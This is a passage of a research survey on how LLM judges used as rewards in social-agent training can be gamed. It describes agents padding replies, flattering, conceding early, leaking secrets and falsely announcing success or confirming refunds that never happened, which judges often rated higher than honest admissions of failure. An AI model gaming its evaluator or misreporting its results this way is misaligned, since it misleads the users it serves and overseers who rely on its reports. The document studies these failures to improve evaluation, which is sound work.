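A single pair proves little, because the same judge may give a transcript a 5 on one reading and a 6 on the next. With 50 negotiations, if the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of their average is 1/√50, or about 0.14, so a bias of half a point would stand out clearly. If the researcher compared 50 short conversations with 50 unrelated long ones, and goal scores had a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error would be 0.5 and the same bias would be easy to miss.

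The padded line above is both longer and more flattering, so this pair can't show which feature the judge responds to. Two more versions would separate them, one that is long but plain and one that is short but flattering. The mean goal scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Long | 5.2 | 6.0 |

In this example, length adds 0.2 points and flattery adds 0.3, but together they add 1.0, so a test of length alone would show only a small problem. *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats sentences within single answers to make them longer and strictly worse. A further version of this example could repeat the buyer's sentences in the same way to test whether the judge penalizes obvious filler.

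People should score the same versions to test whether they also give the padded buyer an extra point. If they do, comparing the judge's scores with human ratings would not reveal the error. The padding should also resemble what training produces, because a judge might detect a fivefold increase in length but miss a smaller one.

A real seller might have responded to the compliments, and the test cannot detect that. To find out whether warmth lowers the price, the researcher would have to let warm and plain buyers negotiate separately with a range of sellers and compare the prices.

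None of the SOTOPIA studies described so far ran a matched-pair test, but one could help explain a discrepancy in Yu and colleagues' results. When they added the relationship and knowledge rewards, the agent's utterances grew longer, and GPT-4o's goal score rose by about half a point more than the human rating did. Someone could pad the goal-only agent's turns to match the longer utterances, without changing any outcome, and have GPT-4o score the conversations again. If the score rose by about half a point, padding would account for most of the discrepancy, while an increase close to zero would largely rule it out as the cause.

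## Can an agent score by agreeing early or announcing success?

Suppose an agent's social goal is to sell a used bicycle for at least $450. The agent asks for $520, and the buyer offers $400. The agent replies, "You've got a deal at $400. I'm so glad we found a price that makes both of us happy!" The buyer thanks the agent and arranges to collect the bicycle.

This reply combines two behaviours. The agent gave up part of its goal for a harmonious ending (*premature agreement*), and it described the outcome as a success for both sides although the transcript shows that it missed its own goal (*claimed success*). Either can happen alone. A seller can accept $400 without calling it a success, or it can announce a sale at $450 that the buyer never agreed to.

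### Scoring the bicycle sale by hand

The right goal score depends on whether $450 was the seller's limit or only a target. If the seller would rather keep the bicycle than take less, $450 is its *reservation price*, and we can measure how well it did by the fraction of the possible surplus it captures. If the buyer would have paid up to $500, the possible surplus is $50, so a sale at $470 gives the seller 20/50, or 0.4. No sale gives it 0, and a sale at $400 gives it −50/50, or −1. The $400 sale leaves the seller worse off than walking away, so its goal score should be no higher than the score for a polite refusal. A 0 or 1 seems right. If $450 was only a target, like the prices in the phone sale, the seller got 89% of what it wanted, and a 5 or 6 is defensible.

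The cheerful closing announcement shouldn't change the score in either case, because the seller's goal wasn't to make the buyer happy. If a judge gives the hard-floor version an 8, it may be counting any sale as a success or relying on the announcement. Deleting the announcement and scoring the conversation again would help show which. If the score stays at 8, the announcement wasn't the cause.

Agreeing quickly isn't a mistake in itself, and the bicycle deal is premature because of its price. In one episode of *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, the model Gemma plays a seller with a minimum price of 43.6 against a buyer with a maximum of 72.7. Gemma opens at 75, drops to 68, and closes the deal in two rounds with 84% of the surplus.

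### Models give in before any social training

Zhou and colleagues noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 proposed compromises where people held out. Later studies of negotiation found similar behavior in models that had no training on social goals.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) had pairs of agents hold 160 negotiations over several issues. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average. The transcripts read like competent bargaining, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have helped one side without hurting the other. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. Both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, yet 76.6% of deals failed to include it. The paper attributes these poor deals to poor understanding of the other side's interests, so eagerness to please may not be the main cause. A judge that rewards negotiations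 for ending smoothly would overrate most of these deals.

Language models agree very often in negotiations, but they don't always agree too fast. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. But it also found that some buyers kept demanding reductions after the seller had stated its minimum, and the negotiation deadlocked. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents agreed 99.4% of the time when the seller moved first, but took about three rounds, while perfectly rational agents would have averaged 1.5.

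A prompt alone can change how much an agent concedes. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) reports refund negotiations in which agents told to be highly agreeable had conceded over 40% by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the dialogue. SOTOPIA gives every character a personality, so some of the concessions in its transcripts may be accurate role-play.

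Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, offer training on human feedback as a possible explanation, which Zhou and colleagues also suspected for GPT-4. A model that such training has made agreeable may concede early even when it can reason well about the bargain.

### Training can strengthen or weaken the habit

The clearest evidence that training can make agents accept bad deals comes from price bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), a model first learned from examples to be selective about deals, and reinforcement learning then made it less selective. The paper traces the problem to the reward, which is 0 both when an agent sensibly walks away and when it accepts a deal worse than no deal. Under that rule, the bicycle seller gets 0 whether it takes the $400 or refuses it. A seller that accepts every offer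 therefore loses no reward on bad deals and still earns some on good ones. The paper proposes an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price.

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) deliberately goes further by giving its seller a fixed penalty for ending without a deal. The penalty is worse than the seller's worst possible contract, so accepting any contract is the right choice under those rules. But an agent that did the same in the bicycle sale would take the $400.

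Other rewards make agents firmer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares models before and after training on negotiation. The starting model often moved quickly towards agreement when it met resistance, even when this gave away a lot of value. The trained model held good positions for longer, rejected bad offers and conceded on issues that were worth little to it. Being firmer didn't lose the agent deals. In a task based on Craigslist sales, reinforcement learning cut failed negotiations to 0.5%, from 4.5% for a version trained only by imitation.

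In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the buyer's reward depended on the price. At first, its opening offers were so low that the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell to its lowest point in training. The buyer then learned to make higher opening offers, and the share recovered.

No comparable before-and-after measurement exists for goals that a judge scores. Wang and colleagues, who developed SocialRL, say their agents still compromise too much and suggest *goal floors*, limits below which an agent may not concede. They don't report how often this happens, so it's unclear whether training made it more or less common.

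In one of their sample scenarios, the judge didn't reward the untrained agent's habit of agreeing early. Ethan has to get his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. The untrained agent, playing Ethan, tells Benjamin to take his time and then praises a one-minute limit that Benjamin proposes. The judge gives it a 0 for the goal. The trained agent proposes a timer, the two settle on ninety seconds, and the judge gives it a 1. The relationship score is the same in both dialogues, even though the trained agent is firmer.

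### Compromise in OMAR

Of the social studies, *One Model, All Roles* (2026), by Jiang, Shi and colleagues at Microsoft and three universities, provides the most evidence about compromise. Their method, OMAR, uses *self-play*, in which a single model plays every participant and learns from all the roles at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on SOTOPIA conversations. Each conversation continued from at most two rounds of existing dialogue and allowed up to five turns per participant, ending sooner if any participant reached its goal or left. GPT-5 then scored each participant on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score became that participant's reward.

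The researchers tested the trained model in 100 conversations with untrained Qwen, again using a GPT-5 model as the judge. The improvements on SOTOPIA's own dimensions were moderate but consistent. They were larger on five new measures not used in the reward (persuasion, empathy, commitments, mutual benefit and compromise seeking), and largest on compromise seeking.

Compromise seeking may be real skill. When two goals conflict, the best available outcome is often a compromise, and untrained Qwen hadn't learned to cooperate with the trained model's habits. But Jiang and colleagues define compromise seeking as flexibility and a willingness to find middle ground for partial success. That definition measures an attitude, and the bicycle seller would score well on it. The researchers link the behaviour to the judge, because partial fulfilment keeps the conversation moving and earns higher partial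 scores. They report no human ratings for these conversations, and a bias toward compromise in GPT-5's scoring would raise both the training reward and the test scores.

Their examples also show how a compromise can look better than it is. One character wants fried chicken, and his friend wants to eat healthily. He proposes fried chicken tonight and promises a salad bar tomorrow. The episode ends before then, so he never has to keep the promise, yet a judge may count it as progress for both. In another example, a seller who wants $2.00 a pound for apples offers $1.80 for a bulk order and adds that she will arrange delivery. A judge that looks only at the price overlooks her delivery costs.

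Scenarios in which the agent can reach its whole goal could separate skill from a preference for compromise. If the bicycle buyer is willing to pay $500, a good negotiator should get at least $450. An agent that has merely learned what the judge scores highly will still offer to meet in the middle. In most SOTOPIA scenarios the two agents' goals conflict, which makes this difference hard to see.

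### Poor turns that share in a good ending

Jiang and colleagues report a different kind of reward hacking, in which the models repeated their instructions, mixed languages and copied what other participants had just said. OMAR gives one reward for a whole conversation and passes it back to the earlier turns, so a poor turn can earn credit when the conversation ends well.

The problem was worse in Werewolf, a game in which villagers vote to eliminate hidden werewolves. One team always wins, so somebody receives the full reward even if everyone talks badly. The fault is in how training divides the credit, since the reward correctly reflects who won and no judge has been fooled. This is a looser use of the term "reward hacking" than applying it to errors or omissions in the scoring.

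The researchers took three countermeasures:

- They first trained the model to imitate good conversations.
- They had GPT-5 check every utterance for naturalness, some sign of reasoning, correct format and known faults such as mixed languages. An utterance that failed got a turn-level reward of zero, so a good ending couldn't earn it positive credit.
- They stopped training when many turns failed these checks or when the model's output kept growing more random.

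Without these measures, they write, training easily collapsed into severe reward hacking. Even with them, they still describe it as a central challenge.

The turn filter would do little to catch premature agreement. The bicycle seller's reply sounds natural, gives a reason, follows the format and repeats nothing, so it would pass all four checks. The filter would have to compare the offered price with the seller's private goal to catch it.

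### What the training rules encourage

The incentives in this part follow from the published rules. None of these studies tested whether agents respond to them, so this is analysis.

Ending an episode when a participant reaches its goal saves computation, but it requires a way to detect that the goal has been reached. If detection relies on the agent's own words, the agent can end the conversation by announcing success before its partner objects. A turn limit also leaves the last utterance unanswered. In OMAR, all participants speak at the same time, so nobody can answer anyone else's final turn.

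OMAR also uses a turn decay factor of 0.9. If this works as an ordinary discount, each extra turn reduces the value of the final reward by 10%. Suppose the bicycle seller can close now for a score of 7. Waiting one more turn is worthwhile only if it expects a score of at least 7/0.9, or about 7.8, and waiting three turns only if it expects at least 7/0.9³, or about 9.6. That may be reasonable when time matters, but speed isn't part of a goal such as "sell for at least $450". The discount favors early agreement even if the judge scores every ending correctly.

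Rewards for individual turns can instead favor an agent that talks longer without succeeding. SocialRL gives up to 0.3 for the quality of each turn and 1 for success at the end, with a discount of 0.95 per turn. If an agent meets 80% of the criteria on every turn, it earns 0.24 each time. Discounted to the first turn, its total reward is about 1.93 for ten turns that end in failure and about 1.59 for success on the third turn.

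Wang and colleagues instruct the judge in their rubric to mark down both needless stalling and premature closing, which should weaken this incentive. The turn rewards evidently helped overall. When GPT-5.5 was the partner, the study's own judge put the agent's goal success at 63.3% with the rewards and 53.2% without them.

Self-play is harder to analyse. It might seem that a model playing both sides would simply learn to give in, because both roles benefit from a deal. But OMAR trains each role on its own score, so firmness still pays when it works. Take these invented scores for a participant, which depend on what it does and what its partner does:

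| | Partner holds firm | Partner gives ground |
|---|---|---|
| Participant holds firm | 2 | 9 |
| Participant gives ground | 3 | 6 |

When its partner concedes, an agent earns 9 by holding firm and 6 by conceding too. If the judge instead scored harmony higher, giving 8 when both concede and 7 for a win that leaves the partner unhappy, conceding would be the better choice whatever the partner does. In OMAR, this could happen without the judge misreading anything, because the reward includes the relationship score along with the goal score.

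Self-play could also make false claims more convincing. A model that learns to announce that everyone is satisfied also plays the partner, and may learn to agree with the announcement. The transcript then contains the partner's confirmation, which is the evidence a careful judge looks for. Jiang and colleagues tested against untrained Qwen, which partly guards against this because that partner hasn't learned to agree with such announcements.

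### Why a claim can pass as a fact

Physical actions in SOTOPIA exist only as text, so the judge can't score the role-play unless it treats what participants write about their own actions as true. If the seller writes that he wheels the bicycle out of the garage, then in the story he has done so.

The same trust is a mistake when the claim concerns someone else. The seller can't create an agreement by writing "we agreed on $450", because that takes the buyer's consent. He also can't make the buyer pay by writing that he checks his banking app and sees the money. The agent has made up that evidence and presented it as an action. When a claim depends on the partner, a judge should look for the partner's own words, as SocialRL's goal judge does.

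### Judges that believe the agent

The SOTOPIA studies covered so far didn't test whether judges score false claims of success as real success. The best evidence comes from customer service, where a database records what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations in which agents from eight model families handled airline, retail and telecom requests. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations, the agent told the customer that the job was done. For example, it might confirm a refund that wasn't in the database.

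Advani then asked five language models to judge a sample of 295 conversations under several prompts. The models had trouble telling false successes from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, a ROC-AUC of 0.64 (0.5 is guessing), when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't raise the best score.

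The comparison most relevant to training is between failures where the agent claimed success and failures where it admitted that it couldn't help. A judge that scored only the outcome would rate them equally, but Advani's judges rated the false claim as more successful in roughly 70% to 82% of comparisons. An agent trained on these ratings would score higher by lying about a failure than by admitting it.

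Advani also ran a small matched-pair test. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving everything else unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). An agent could easily learn a trick that works that often.

This is a single-author workshop paper, and its judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Advani identified false successes by searching closing messages for typical phrases, though a human check of 200 cases confirmed 91.5% of the labels. The conversations did contain usable evidence, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Its score fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

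Checking only the final state has its own weakness, because an agent can reach the right result improperly. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), GPT-5's success rate on retail requests fell from 0.79 to 0.58 once success also required following the correct procedure. A bicycle seller who gets $450 by inventing a rival buyer would pass a check on the price alone.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to check an agent's account against separate evidence. Its agents review collections of files and write reports on them. The judge sees the report and a log-based measurement of which files the agent opened, but not the transcript. It can then distinguish a false claim to have read everything from a gap that the agent admits or doesn't mention. A rough equivalent for negotiation would be to give the judge the seller's claim and only the buyer's side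 of the conversation. If the buyer never accepts $450, the judge would have no evidence for the seller's claim of a deal at that price, however confidently the seller states it.

Catching a false announcement of success depends on the partner speaking up. In Advani's telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed false success in 3% of failures. Advani suggests that the customer's ability to check explains the low rate, but treats this as a hypothesis because there were only 15 such cases in a single domain. A buyer in SOTOPIA could provide a similar check by replying that he never agreed to $450, but an accommodating model may instead thank the seller and arrange to collect the bicycle.

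## Does scoring several dimensions make the judge harder to fool?

Suppose the phone buyer bullies the seller down to $440. A judge that scores only the goal gives this a high score, because the goal is only about the price. If training also rewards the relationship, the buyer loses some reward for the bullying. The main argument for scoring several dimensions is that a trick which raises one score often lowers another. Yu and colleagues make this argument for Sotopia-RL and claim that its multi-dimensional reward reduces reward hacking.

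The argument assumes that the judge's errors on different dimensions are independent, but the same judge scores every dimension from the same transcript. A long, warm reply can look like progress towards the goal, a better relationship and new information. If the judge overrates such replies on every dimension, adding dimensions repeats the same error.

### When an average removes an error

Suppose the reward is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1. If the judge scores a reply 0.1 too high on the goal alone, the average rises by only 0.033. If it scores the reply 0.1 too high on all three, the average rises by 0.1, the same increase as if the goal score were the whole reward.

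GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the spread of the rewards in a group, and averaging also shrinks the real differences between replies. If the three scores vary independently and equally, their average has 1/√3, or 58%, of the spread of a single score. The table shows how strongly an error then influences the agent, ignoring the error's own small effect on the spread.

| | Goal-only reward | Average of three |
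|---|---|---|
| Spread of real differences | 0.20 | 0.115 |
| Push from an error of 0.1 on the goal alone | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Push from an error of 0.1 on all three | 0.50 | 0.87 |

So averaging weakens a trick that works on only one dimension and strengthens one that works on every dimension. Real scores on different dimensions are probably correlated to some extent, which reduces the strengthening. If they were perfectly correlated, the shared error would have the same effect as before, 0.50.

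Averaging also lets a high score on one dimension offset a low score on another. A buyer who scores 0.5 on goal, relationship and knowledge averages 0.5. A buyer who scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 averages 0.6, so training reinforces the second buyer's behavior despite the worse price. This can happen even when every score is accurate. Preventing it requires a limit on how far the goal score may fall, which an average doesn't set.

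### The Sotopia-RL reward

For the goal, Yu and colleagues give an utterance the label *r* = *G* × *A*, the goal score times its share of the credit, and they label it for relationship and knowledge in the same way. They then rescale the labels within each dimension, using the lowest and highest labels for that dimension:

scaled label = (label − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The reward is the plain average of the three scaled labels:

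reward = (goal + relationship + knowledge) / 3

A phone conversation might score 8 for goal, 3 for relationship and 4 for knowledge. If one of the buyer's lines gets credits of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, multiplying each score by its credit gives labels of 4, 3 and 2. If the labels run from 0 to 10 for goal and knowledge and from −5 to 5 for relationship, they scale to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The reward is the average of the scaled labels, about 0.47.

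Each line's reward is the conversation's score multiplied by the line's credit, so a clever line in a failed negotiation gets little reward. Any error in the conversation's score also carries over to the lines. If GPT-4o scores the conversation two points too high, a line with a credit of 0.5 gets one point too many, and a line with full credit gets two.

The rescaling puts the dimensions on a common scale, but it can magnify errors on a dimension where the labels vary little. If the relationship labels ran only from 0 to 4, a one-point error would become 0.25 after scaling, compared with 0.1 for the goal. Polite conversations between GPT models, which supplied the labels, could plausibly produce such a narrow range.

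Two thirds of the reward now comes from dimensions on which the judge is probably less reliable. In the original SOTOPIA validation, GPT-4's scores matched human ratings less closely for relationship than for goal, and much less closely for knowledge. GPT-4o may do better, but averaging three scores doesn't help much if two are unreliable.

### What the ablations show

Yu and colleagues trained separate agents with different combinations of rewards. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on the hard scenarios, with the cloned model as the partner.

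| Rewarded dimensions | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour cloning) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| Believability | 6.93 | 2.66 | 4.56 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |
| The same three and believability | 6.30 | 2.16 | 4.50 |

The agent rewarded only for relationships scored as well on the goal as the agent rewarded only for the goal. Across all 90 scenarios, it scored higher, at 8.33 against 8.11. Friendliness may actually persuade people, or at least the cloned model. Alternatively, GPT-4o may give a pleasant conversation a higher goal score than the outcome deserves.

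The rest of the table doesn't settle this. If a pleasant impression raised every score, training on the goal should have raised the relationship score too, but it stayed at 2.49. The knowledge score, however, rose by more than a point whichever single dimension the researchers rewarded. That could mean the agents asked better questions, or that they wrote more text for the judge to count as information. Human ratings of the relationship-only agent would help, but Sotopia-RL's human evaluation didn't include that agent.

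The gain from combining three dimensions is also fragile. When the researchers doubled the weight of any one dimension, the goal score dropped from 7.81 to between 7.05 and 7.41, which erased at least two thirds of the 0.60-point gain over the goal-only reward. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the plain average as a robust choice and say in the main text that the weights have little impact. Because the score is this sensitive to the weights, the 7.81 may be partly due to a lucky training run. A paired test gave p < 0.05, but it compared conversations, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if someone trained the agent again.

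Scoring more dimensions does not always make a better reward. Adding believability to the reward lowered the agent's goal score below the cloned model's. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with reaching goals and distracts the reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding believability alone raised the goal score to 6.93. The four-dimension agent's believability score also fell, from 9.01 to 8.78, even though training rewarded it.

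Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to robustness: scoring several dimensions makes the reward model more robust, so the agent is less likely to overfit to it. They show that the combined reward has less variance than the single ones, and that the agent's goal score takes longer to level off. However, their explanation gets little support from another of their experiments, in which the cloned model wrote several candidate replies at each turn and different reward models picked the best. Picking with the goal-only reward model gave a goal score of 6.97, while the combined model gave 6.85, hardly above the 6.76 without any picking.

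The combined model could still be better for training, since a model that picks slightly worse replies may hold up longer when an agent optimises against it. That would be real protection against hacking, but it would also be consistent with an agent that found, and kept exploiting, something the judge scores highly on all three dimensions. The human ratings hardly rose, which favours the second explanation, but there are too few of them to establish it.

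Scoring several dimensions also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting an easy partner. Wang and colleagues, who developed SocialRL, re-implemented Sotopia-RL and tested it on the same hard scenarios. Sotopia-RL scored 1.75 points higher than their cloned agent when the partner was Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.77 points lower when the partner was GPT-5.5.

### Secrets that nobody rewarded

The three-dimension agent got worse at keeping secrets, which its reward did not include. On SOTOPIA's scale from −10 to 0, its mean score on all scenarios was −0.61, compared with −0.09 for the cloned model. On the hard scenarios, the score fell from 0.00 to −0.26.

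The mean of −0.61 is small because most conversations involve no leak. It is the mean you would get if about 11 of the 180 conversations had the worst possible score and the rest scored zero. The versions with one weight doubled did worse, at −0.74, −1.18 and −1.31. Agents trained on a single dimension scored between −0.03 and −0.06, so rewarding knowledge or relationships alone didn't cause the problem.

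One possible explanation is that confiding in someone raises all three rewards. It brings the other person closer, invites information in return and may help to persuade them, and none of the rewards penalizes it. Another is that the agent's replies were about twice as long as the cloned model's, which gave it more chances to say too much. Nobody has tested either explanation.

If the agent earns its higher reward by revealing things it should have kept secret, it is hacking the reward through an omission in the rubric. The overall score rose from 3.55 to 3.94, which makes the problem easy to overlook. The agent lost 0.52 points on secrets but gained 1.44 on knowledge, and the average weights those points equally. The loss on secrets could also be larger than measured, because the judge in the original SOTOPIA study was lenient about leaks.

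Rewarding secrecy as well might fix this. But adding a dimension can also spoil the training, as happened with believability, and any list of dimensions will leave out some aspect of behaviour.

### Criteria written for each turn

SocialRL uses more dimensions than Sotopia-RL and makes each one more concrete. Wang and colleagues score every turn on goal advancement, strategic positioning, relational attunement (handling the partner's feelings), persona consistency, contextual coherence and turn quality. For each dimension, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria that fit that point in the conversation. For the phone buyer, a criterion might be "Names a price below the seller's last offer" or "Gives a reason for the lower price". The dimension's score is the share of its criteria that the reply meets.

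The weights depend on the stage of the conversation, which the model infers from the dialogue. They favour coherence, character and rapport in early turns, and the goal and strategy in middle turns. In late turns, they balance closing the deal with keeping the relationship. No dimension may have a weight above 0.5.

Parts of this design are meant to counter known shortcuts. Under its instructions, the model must not confuse the partner's approval with progress towards the goal. The turn quality dimension covers padding, stalling and closing too early, so a padded reply should lose points on at least that dimension. None of Sotopia-RL's three dimensions penalises length directly.

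One model reads the reply, writes the criteria, marks the reply against them and proposes the weights, all in a single call. This is a weakness because a charming reply may lead the model to write criteria that the reply happens to pass. The agent might also influence the weights by continuing to chat, since the model may then treat the conversation as still at an early stage and keep rewarding rapport. Wang and colleagues' safeguards catch malformed or extreme weights, but not reasonable-looking weights that suit the agent. An easy way to test for bias in the criteria would be to have the model write them before it sees the reply.

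The human check covered the turn scores as well as the final verdicts. Three annotators rated 497 turns from 100 conversations, and their average ratings correlated at 0.816 with the model's scores. For the change in the relationship over a whole conversation, the correlation was 0.946. Both correlations are high, but the paper doesn't report them by dimension, so the model could score one of the six dimensions poorly without it showing in the overall figures.

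The extra dimensions aren't enough by themselves, because a reward with six dimensions produced almost no gain without a suitable way of assigning credit to turns. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B agent reached its goal in 52.5% of conversations, and the full method raised this to 63.3%. The full method uses PPO, a training algorithm that compares each result with a prediction of how the conversation was likely to go. When the researchers kept the same reward but replaced PPO with GRPO, the success rate was only 53.4%.

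The gain also wasn't universal. On the hard SOTOPIA scenarios with GPT-5.5 as the partner, training lowered the goal score of two of the four models, from 6.58 to 5.94 for Qwen3-8B and from 7.05 to 6.22 for Gemma-3-4B. Relationship scores rose for both. These models may have given up some of their goals to get along better, and Wang and colleagues name over-compromise as a remaining problem.

### Rewarding a stated strategy

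*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (August 2026) addresses the concern that agents may learn "shortcut utterances" instead of social reasoning. Its agent thinks about the situation and writes a strategy, then writes a reply that follows it. Training rewards both steps.

The reply's goal reward depends on how much it changes the goal score. If the score was *s* before the reply and changes by *g*, the method scales the change by the room that was left:

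scaled change = *g* / (10 − *s*) for a rise, or *g* / *s* for a fall

goal reward = (scaled change + 1) / 2

A rise from 4 to 7 gains half of the points still available and earns a reward of 0.75, while a rise from 9 to 10 gains all of them and earns the maximum reward of 1. This keeps late progress worthwhile, but it makes a one-point judging error matter much more near the top of the scale. For example, a buyer who has nearly closed the deal could earn the full reward with one overconfident sentence.

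The judge can give different goal scores to almost identical dialogues, so the method first calculates the variance of the goal scores for a group of candidate replies. If the variance is above a threshold, the method reinforces replies based on the goal reward. If it is below the threshold, the method instead rewards replies for how well they follow the strategy, which another judge rates from 1 to 5.

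This should help with small errors that GRPO would otherwise magnify. Suppose eight replies deserve the same score, the judge gives an extra point for warmth, and the threshold is 0.2 (an invented value). If one reply is warm, the variance is 0.11, so the method ignores the error. With two warm replies, the variance is 0.19, still below the threshold. With three, it is 0.23, and the method uses the biased goal scores. The threshold can therefore keep a rare habit from spreading, but it gives no protection once the habit is fairly common.

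When the goal scores don't count, the agent can exploit the strategy score by writing a strategy that is easy to follow, such as "stay friendly and look for a compromise". The method tries to prevent this by rewarding the strategy itself. A judge gives up to 5 points for how well it predicts the strategy will work, and up to 2 more for including both guidance and an objective for the turn. The strategy also earns credit when a reply based on it makes progress toward the goal. A vague strategy should score lower on these measures, but only if the judge can tell a good plan from one that merely sounds sensible.

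The main result is a goal score 7.32% higher than GPT-4o's, with GPT-4o as the partner. This is evidence that the method works on SOTOPIA's own measure, but it doesn't resolve the researchers' question about shortcuts, because a judge's goal score could rise whether or not the agent took them. Resolving it would require human ratings of the same conversations, or testing the agent on goals with checkable outcomes.

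### Detailed rubrics outside social tasks

The best controlled evidence on whether detailed rubrics prevent hacking comes from medicine, science and instruction following. In these studies, a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. These criteria are more like SocialRL's turn criteria than SOTOPIA's broad dimensions. Each answer is a single reply, with no conversation partner to respond to it.

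*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had just started to accept. They counted an acceptance as wrong only if three stronger judges all rejected the criterion.

| Training judge | Medicine: new credit that was wrong | Science: new credit that was wrong |
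|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria were wrong acceptances. Late in training, about two thirds of the credit the agent had newly learned to earn came from wrong acceptances. On a separate medical benchmark, the agent trained with the weak judge also lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200. Larger agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

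The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong acceptances into three groups of similar size. The judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a loosely related point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. All three have likely counterparts in the phone sale:

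- The criterion asks for a price below $454 and a definite agreement, and the buyer gets only the price.
- The seller says "that could work", and the judge counts it as acceptance.
- The buyer talks persuasively about the price, and the judge counts that as getting a lower one.

SocialRL's final judge guards against the second mistake by requiring a quotation. Breaking a goal into criteria doesn't prevent any of these mistakes, because a judge can make them just as easily on a short question as on a long one.

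Even with the strong judge, graders who ignored the rubric preferred the original model. The trained agent had improved on completeness and on criteria that an answer meets by including something, but had got worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. The researchers think criteria that reward inclusion encourage long answers full of claims, though their evidence is a correlation.

This probably transfers to social goals better than the percentages do. SOTOPIA's knowledge dimension scores whether a participant gained new information, and its goal completion dimension scores signs of progress. Both reward what is present in the conversation, and neither deducts points for surplus text. Sotopia-RL's replies are longer, as one would expect from such a reward, but this does not prove hacking.

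The same study describes a warning signal that doesn't require another judge. The researchers showed the agent the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. Over each training run, this likelihood closely tracked the stronger judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time. The equivalent for a social agent would be to show it the scoring instructions for each dimension, but it isn't clear that this would work, because the quality of a negotiator's line also depends on the reply.

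### A planted bias beside an honest rubric

The planted-bias experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also shows whether the rest of a rubric holds an agent back. Its test environment, called CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer honestly against the full rubric. A second checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus when it finds it:

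training reward = honest score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers can then track the honest score separately and see when it diverges from the training reward. Whenever the agent, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus, the honest score levelled off or fell while the training reward kept rising. The table shows how some of these agents did on tests related to their training. Each column covers separate agents trained for that kind of task.

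| Training | Medical benchmark | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Honest rubric only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Rubric and bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Rubric and bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

The honest rubric remained in the reward throughout, and the agent could have collected the bonus and still given good answers. When the shortcut was self-praise, the agent still ended up worse than before training. Other criteria therefore don't reliably prevent an agent from using a shortcut, even when the judge scores them honestly. They can do so only if the shortcut reduces the agent's reward on those criteria by more than it adds elsewhere.

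A different judge could fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising agent trained for instruction following scored 10.5, while the honestly trained agent scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors the same features as the original judge.

The bonus was large and obvious, so these results show what can happen but not how often. Researchers could easily run a social version by adding a small bonus for warmth to the goal score alone in one training run, and to the goal, relationship and knowledge scores in another. If averaging protects the agent, warmth should spread more slowly in the first run than under a goal-only reward with the same bonus. The second run would show how much of that protection remains when the dimensions share an error.

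### Removing criteria at random

If an agent exploits criteria because they stay the same, researchers can vary which ones count. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all candidate answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

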